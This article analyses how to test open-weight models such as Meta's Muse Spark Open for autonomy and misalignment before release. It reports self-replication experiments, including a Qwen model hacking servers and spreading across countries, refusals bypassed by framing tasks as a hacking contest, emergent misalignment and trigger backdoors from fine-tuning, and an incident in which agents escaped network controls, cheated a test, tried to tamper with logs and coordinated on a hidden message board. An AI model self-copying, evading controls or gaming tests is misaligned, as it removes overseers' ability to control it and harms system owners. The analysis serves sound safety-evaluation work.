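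Meta could argue that the release adds little to what people can already download. In Meta's tests of the obstacles to making weapons, an unnamed open-weight model matched Muse Spark on carrying out an operation (both scored 92%) and beat it on biological threats (56.3% to 50%). Muse Spark was ahead only on chemical threats (66.7% to 53.3%). The argument about marginal risk is fair, but under the revised "net new" criterion, help that people already get from other AI models is not supposed to count.

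The earlier ratings for loss of control are only partly reassuring about Muse Spark Open. A model rated moderate before safeguards needs no monitoring under the framework, but Muse Spark 1.0 passed largely because it was not good enough at long projects and hidden tasks, and Meta advertises Muse Spark Open as excelling at "long-horizon tasks" and complex software engineering. If the new model has improved at these, it may reach checkpoints that Muse Spark 1.0 did not, and its agentic misalignment score would then need to be below 50%, compared with 47.7% for Muse Spark 1.0.

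### Why Meta keeps its strongest models closed

Three days before publishing Muse Spark Open, Meta unveiled two stronger models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, according to AFP's *Meta Unveils New Open-Weight AI Model To Rival Chinese Competition* (2026). Meta offers them only through its own services. According to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief of AI, cited security and performance as the reasons the company generally does not open its most advanced technology. He still expects open models to dominate the industry and wants the United States to remain at the centre of their development.

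Meta's assessment of Muse Wonder gives some support to the security reason for withholding its weights. Help Net Security's *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (2026) reports that Meta could not rule out high chemical and biological risk without safeguards. With protections in place, Meta rated the remaining risk moderate or lower in all three domains, including loss of control. A company that relies on protections it operates itself has a good reason not to publish the weights. But Muse Spark 1.0 had the same chemical and biological rating before safeguards, and Meta went on to publish a later version of it, so the rating alone can't explain why one model is open and the other closed.

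Mark Zuckerberg's earlier remarks suggest that concern about self-improving AI may have contributed. In the 2025 essay urging care about what to open-source, he also wrote that Meta's systems had begun to improve themselves. The Decoder quotes him calling the improvement "slow for now, but undeniable". He did not specify a level of self-improvement at which Meta would withhold a model, nor did Wang's brief explanation. Commercial advantage is another possible reason, since Meta sells access to Muse Wonder in competition with OpenAI and Anthropic.

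Under the April framework, either the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk, who reports to him, approves a release. The Chief AI Officer therefore has the final word on the safety of models that his own division builds. In August, Meta said it would give its independent board of directors authority over the safety criteria for future releases, according to eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI*. The board could then lower the 50% limit or make self-copying a binding threshold, even if the executives responsible for the models disagreed.

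## What would an autonomy or misalignment test for an open release have to measure?

An autonomy test would have to measure the most a model can do without human direction, which malicious fine-tuning can estimate, much as it does for hacking. A misalignment test would have to measure how often a model misbehaves when nobody wants it to. Malicious fine-tuning can't estimate this, because anyone with the weights can train a model to misbehave. The developer would need to test the model both as released and after the kinds of fine-tuning ordinary users do, each time without the monitoring that protects a closed service.

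### Estimating the most a model can do

To test self-copying, for example, an evaluator could train a model to rent servers, move large files and install the software needed to run a model, then give it good tools and tell it to copy itself. If the model still fails, an ordinary copy of it is unlikely to succeed, whatever its aims. As with gpt-oss, the reliability of the result depends on how good the evaluator's training and tools were.

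In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested whether thirty models from eight families could copy themselves without extra training. They gave each model access to a computer's command line. They chose mostly open models because a model has to run locally before it can make a separate copy of itself. One model with 32 billion parameters succeeded in 70% of attempts, but it already had access to the machine it was copying itself to.

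The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, divides the problem into smaller skills in a benchmark called RepliBench. Its tasks include passing a financial service's identity checks and buying computing power from a cloud provider. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers 11 of the 20 tasks. On those tasks, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models exceeded 60%. Models were better at getting money and computing power than at installing themselves on a new machine and keeping access to it.

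RepliBench scores each skill separately. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, May 2026) tested the whole sequence. Each model received the address of a web server with one deliberate security flaw, and had to find the flaw, steal login details, copy the weights and supporting software to the server, and start a working copy. The open models copied themselves, while the closed models, which had no access to their own weights, copied an open one.

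| Model | Weights | Took control of the server | Produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Open | 36% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Open | 81% | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Open | 64% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Open | 58% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Closed | 100% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | 97% | 81% |

These rates exclude attempts in which the model refused, which is right for estimating what an open model can do, since users can remove its refusals. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused 62% of the time at first, but Air and colleagues could get past refusals by presenting the task as a hacking contest or a safety test.

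In a separate run, Qwen3.6-27B started from a single prompt and spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. Each copy attacked the next machine. The researchers stopped the run after the third copy.

The targets were much easier than most real ones. They had no defensive software, stored login details where an intruder could find them, and had the expensive processors needed to run the model. The prompt also gave the target's address. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is probably finding servers that are both vulnerable and powerful enough. But they did not fine-tune any model for the task, so the table doesn't show the most these models could do. A developer that wanted an upper estimate before release would have to do that fine-tuning.

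Publishing a model's weights also lets it copy itself elsewhere without first stealing them, which a closed model would have to do. In some of the successful runs, the agent downloaded the public Qwen weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from its own machine. A test for an open release should therefore assume that the model can always get its own weights.

Anthropic, like OpenAI, has reduced the role of self-copying in its policy. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic once treated the ability to self-copy as a trigger for stronger safeguards, reduced it to a checkpoint in 2024, and dropped it from the relevant thresholds in February 2026. Less than three months later, researchers demonstrated the full self-copying sequence with open models.

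### Why propensity needs a different test

An evaluator could train any sufficiently capable model to copy itself whenever it had the chance. Every such model would then score close to 100%, so the test could not distinguish a model that is safe in ordinary use from one that isn't. Deliberately training a model this way is also misuse, and the ability test already covers what someone could achieve by doing it.

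The remaining harm occurs when the model misbehaves against its users' wishes. Some users will run it as released, and others will fine-tune it on their company's code or customer records. Few will monitor it as closely as a large developer monitors its own service. Evaluators should test the model in those conditions, with the tools and permissions that users are likely to give it.

Default behaviour varies between open models. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) reports alignment scores for 24 models. Closed models averaged 4.05 and open ones 3.41, a gap of about 16% of the scale, and the nine lowest-scoring models were all open. But gpt-oss-120b, an open model, ranked seventh overall, which suggests that open models can do well on such a test. Meta has promised to publish a description of how each frontier model should behave, including accepting shutdown, and to report how well the model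 follows it. That would give outsiders a standard to test an open model against.

Results on self-copying depend heavily on the test setting. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which over half of the models tested tried to copy themselves when researchers gave them control of a computing cluster and put them under operational pressure. AISI, by contrast, had seen no spontaneous attempts in its own evaluations. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that even a perfect RepliBench score would not show that a model would try to copy itself. Neither the 2025 study nor AISI's evaluations give a rate for ordinary use, which developers need when deciding whether to release a model.

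### Emergent misalignment after narrow fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can change a model's propensities in ways the person doing it never intended. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), writing in *Nature*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained security flaws that the model didn't disclose. They then asked it questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On a selected set of questions, it gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, such as that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave none. With GPT-4.1, a later model, the rate was about 50%. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

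Betley and colleagues also trained comparison models, and those trained on secure code did not become broadly misaligned. Neither did models trained on the same flawed code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class. Models trained to stop refusing harmful requests did not become broadly misaligned either, so a study that removes refusals and then measures dangerous skills could miss emergent misalignment completely. OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss began with similar training to remove refusals.

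Later work suggests that the effect is real but far from universal. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced it in GPT-4o and then tested 12 open models from four families. They trained each model on flawed code and, separately, on secure code, and counted only the difference between the two results, because any fine-tuning can weaken a model's alignment somewhat. They tested the models by having them finish neutral sentences. When the sentence was about being betrayed, DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote about ending the friendship after training on secure code, but about threatening the person with a gun after training on flawed code.

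Only two of the 12 open models, each with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned in both training runs. Three others did so in one run. The gpt-oss models did not show the effect. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites another study of open models in which misaligned answers stayed well below 1%. On this evidence, a small model such as Muse Glimmer is less of a worry than Muse Spark Open, which has well over 200 billion parameters, though neither model was in these studies.

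The training data also matters. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports the effects of fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B, an open Meta model, on risky financial advice. The model's rate of misaligned answers rose from zero to 40.7%, and its score on MASK, the honesty benchmark that xAI and Meta use, fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. If the scores are comparable, the original model met xAI's 2025 limit but the fine-tuned one did not, and both met Meta's minimum of 40%.

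Few companies would train a model on advice they knew to be bad, so these experiments may overstate the danger from ordinary fine-tuning. Most of the experiments also used data written at least partly by AI models, and Betley and colleagues say researchers still need to test whether other data has the same effect. But real data contains mistakes, and a company may not check thousands of examples before training on them. A release test could therefore include both clean datasets and datasets with realistic errors.

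Researchers disagree about how easily a user could avoid misalignment by stopping training early. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models usually learned the task before they became misaligned. In 71% of the affected runs, stopping early avoided measurable misalignment and kept at least 90% of the new skill. Betley and colleagues had doubted that this would work, because the skill and the misalignment developed too closely together in their Qwen model. Schreiber and Goldstein tested more models, but they counted a checkpoint as safe if it showed no statistically significant decline in alignment, and they scored only 720 answers per model. They could have missed a small decline. Even if early stopping works well, the developer of an open model can only recommend it.

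A model that scores well at release may not score well after fine-tuning. Schreiber and Goldstein found that better-aligned models tended to deteriorate more, although they acknowledge that this may reflect a general sensitivity to fine-tuning. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* also describes an attempt to prevent this deterioration by changing a model's original training data. All four versions of the data failed, including the one that had produced the best-behaved model before fine-tuning. A developer would therefore need to test both the released model and several fine-tuned copies. Meta's 2026 framework, however, assumes that minor modifications, including minor fine-tuning, leave a model's risk rating unchanged, which is reasonable for many abilities but doubtful for propensities.

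### A marginal-risk calculation

Suppose that evaluators could measure these rates well. A developer would then want to know whether a release adds incidents or prevents them, which depends partly on what people would have used otherwise:

$$\text{added incidents} = N_{\text{new}}\,r_{\text{new}} - N_{\text{displaced}}\,r_{\text{old}}$$

Here $N_{\text{new}}$ is the number of times people run the new model on a task, and $r_{\text{new}}$ is the share of those runs that end in an incident, such as an unrequested break-in. $N_{\text{displaced}}$ is the number of runs that people would otherwise have given to an older model, and $r_{\text{old}}$ is that model's incident rate.

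In this invented example, people run a new model 1,000,000 times, and it causes 2 incidents per 100,000 runs, or 20 in total. The older model causes 3 per 100,000. If the new model displaces 800,000 runs of the older one, it prevents 24 incidents, a net decrease of 4. If it displaces only 500,000, it prevents 15, a net increase of 5. The new model is safer per run in both cases, but total incidents rise in the second because half the runs are tasks that nobody would have given to an AI model before, perhaps because the older one cost too much. The release breaks even at about 667,000 displaced runs.

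Fine-tuning can turn a release that would prevent incidents into one that adds them. Suppose that 100,000 of the million runs use copies that people have fine-tuned on flawed data, and that those runs cause 20 incidents. The other 900,000 runs cause 18, for a total of 38. Even if the new model displaces 800,000 older runs, which would have caused 24 incidents, the release now adds 14 incidents instead of preventing 4. A developer that measured only the model it published would wrongly conclude that the release prevents incidents.

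The older model's rate also has to reflect how people use it. If it is a closed model whose developer catches many bad actions before they do damage, $r_{\text{old}}$ should count only the incidents that get through. An open model with the same propensities would have a higher rate because it lacks that protection.

Uplift doesn't capture accidents or misaligned actions, which accumulate with use. An attacker gains little from a second model that is no more capable than the first. But a new model that gives attackers no uplift could still cause more incidents than its predecessor, either because it misbehaves more often or because it is so useful that people run it far more.

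Rates this low are very hard to measure. To be 95% confident that a model causes fewer than 2 incidents per 100,000 runs, an evaluator would need about 150,000 test runs with no incidents. Reliably distinguishing a rate of 2 per 100,000 from a rate of 3 would take about 4 million runs of each model. Evaluators therefore use scenarios that make misbehaviour more likely, as OpenAI did when it placed tempting targets in front of Astra. They can use these scenarios to find out whether one model is worse than another, but not how often either misbehaves in ordinary use. A closed developer can later estimate that rate from its own records, but an open developer has no such records for copies that other people run.

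### Rare failures that happen together

The formula gives the average number of incidents, regardless of whether they are spread out or happen together. Twenty break-ins on different days would be a nuisance. A 1% chance of 2,000 break-ins in the same week also averages twenty, but it could be a catastrophe, and in 99 cases out of 100 the model would appear to have a perfect record. The second pattern is plausible because copies of a model share its faults. Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning can produce a model that misbehaves only when a trigger, such as a particular word, is present, so tests that never include the trigger would record a rate of zero.

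Faults may also spread between models. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an experiment in which researchers made GPT-4.1 misaligned by training it on insecure code, then had it generate sequences of numbers. Even after they removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, a second model trained on the rest could still become misaligned. Developers often train one model on another's output, so a fault in a popular open model might reappear in others. If it did, displacing one of these models with another would reduce the risk less than the formula implies.

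The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows that a failure can involve many agents at once. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the main cause was an internal-only research model that the company was testing with reduced safeguards. The models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems. Fortune (2026) reported that the models were looking for answers to the test and that OpenAI had found no malicious intent.

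Two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Greenblatt (2026), one of the three, writes in a summary that within four hours the agents found a way to cheat on the whole test. The agents then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept their cheating, and even tried to tamper with logs. Because about 1,200 agents in separate test environments shared an unauthorised message board, their failures were far from independent, and multiplying the number of runs by the failure rate per run would have given a poor estimate of the damage.

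No malicious user was involved in the Hugging Face incident, so a test of how much the models help attackers would not have measured the problem. The models were closed, and OpenAI could still intervene. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the safeguards on its public products would have recognised the activity as unsafe, and it describes plans for stricter network controls and for monitoring the models' reasoning. If people had been running an open model with the same tendencies, each of them would have had to notice the problem and act. The incident does not show how often open models behave this way.

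### Could misuse tests be enough?

A developer could reasonably use the same hacking tests for misuse and autonomy, because a model that can't break into a server for a criminal can't do it on its own initiative either. But skill at hacking does not predict self-copying very well. In tests by Air and colleagues, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B took control of the server more often than Qwen3.6-27B but produced a working copy less than half as often. Claude Opus 4.5 always took control but seldom produced a working copy. A developer would therefore need to test the remaining steps of self-copying too, and even those tests would not show whether the model tends to take the steps unprompted.

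Another argument is that open models are too weak to be dangerous by themselves. If a model can't do something even after malicious fine-tuning, its propensity to try hardly matters, and Meta skips its propensity tests for models that fall short of its loss-of-control checkpoints. Closed models could also give some warning, since AISI's trends report puts open models four to eight months behind them, but that isn't much time to develop a test. Qwen3.6-27B, which needs only one data-centre processor, already matched GPT-5.4 at self-copying, with both succeeding in 33% of attempts. A model that narrowly fails a test at release may pass it a year later, once people have built better tools for it. Lesser harms, such as deleting a customer's files to finish a task, don't require much ability.

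A more serious objection is that the measures are immature. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) point out that reported rates of emergent misalignment depend on a small set of questions, on which AI model judges the answers, and on the cutoff researchers choose. A model can also score as misaligned when it has only become less competent. When they measured eight kinds of misbehaviour separately, in eight open models and with 13 training datasets, models with similar overall rates behaved very differently. Betley and colleagues caution that their questions may not predict harm in practice. A developer would therefore have little basis for blocking a release because a model scored 21% on such a test when the limit was 20%.

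These weaknesses are reasons not to set a precise limit on a single score, but a developer can still run the same tests on its new model and on existing open ones, before and after identical fine-tuning, and publish the results by type of behaviour. Large differences would still be informative. For instance, a developer could commit in advance to delay a release if ordinary fine-tuning made its model try to evade oversight far more often than comparable models given the same fine-tuning. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could help predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. Developers might eventually be able to use this to identify the questions and behaviours most likely to go wrong without training dozens of copies.
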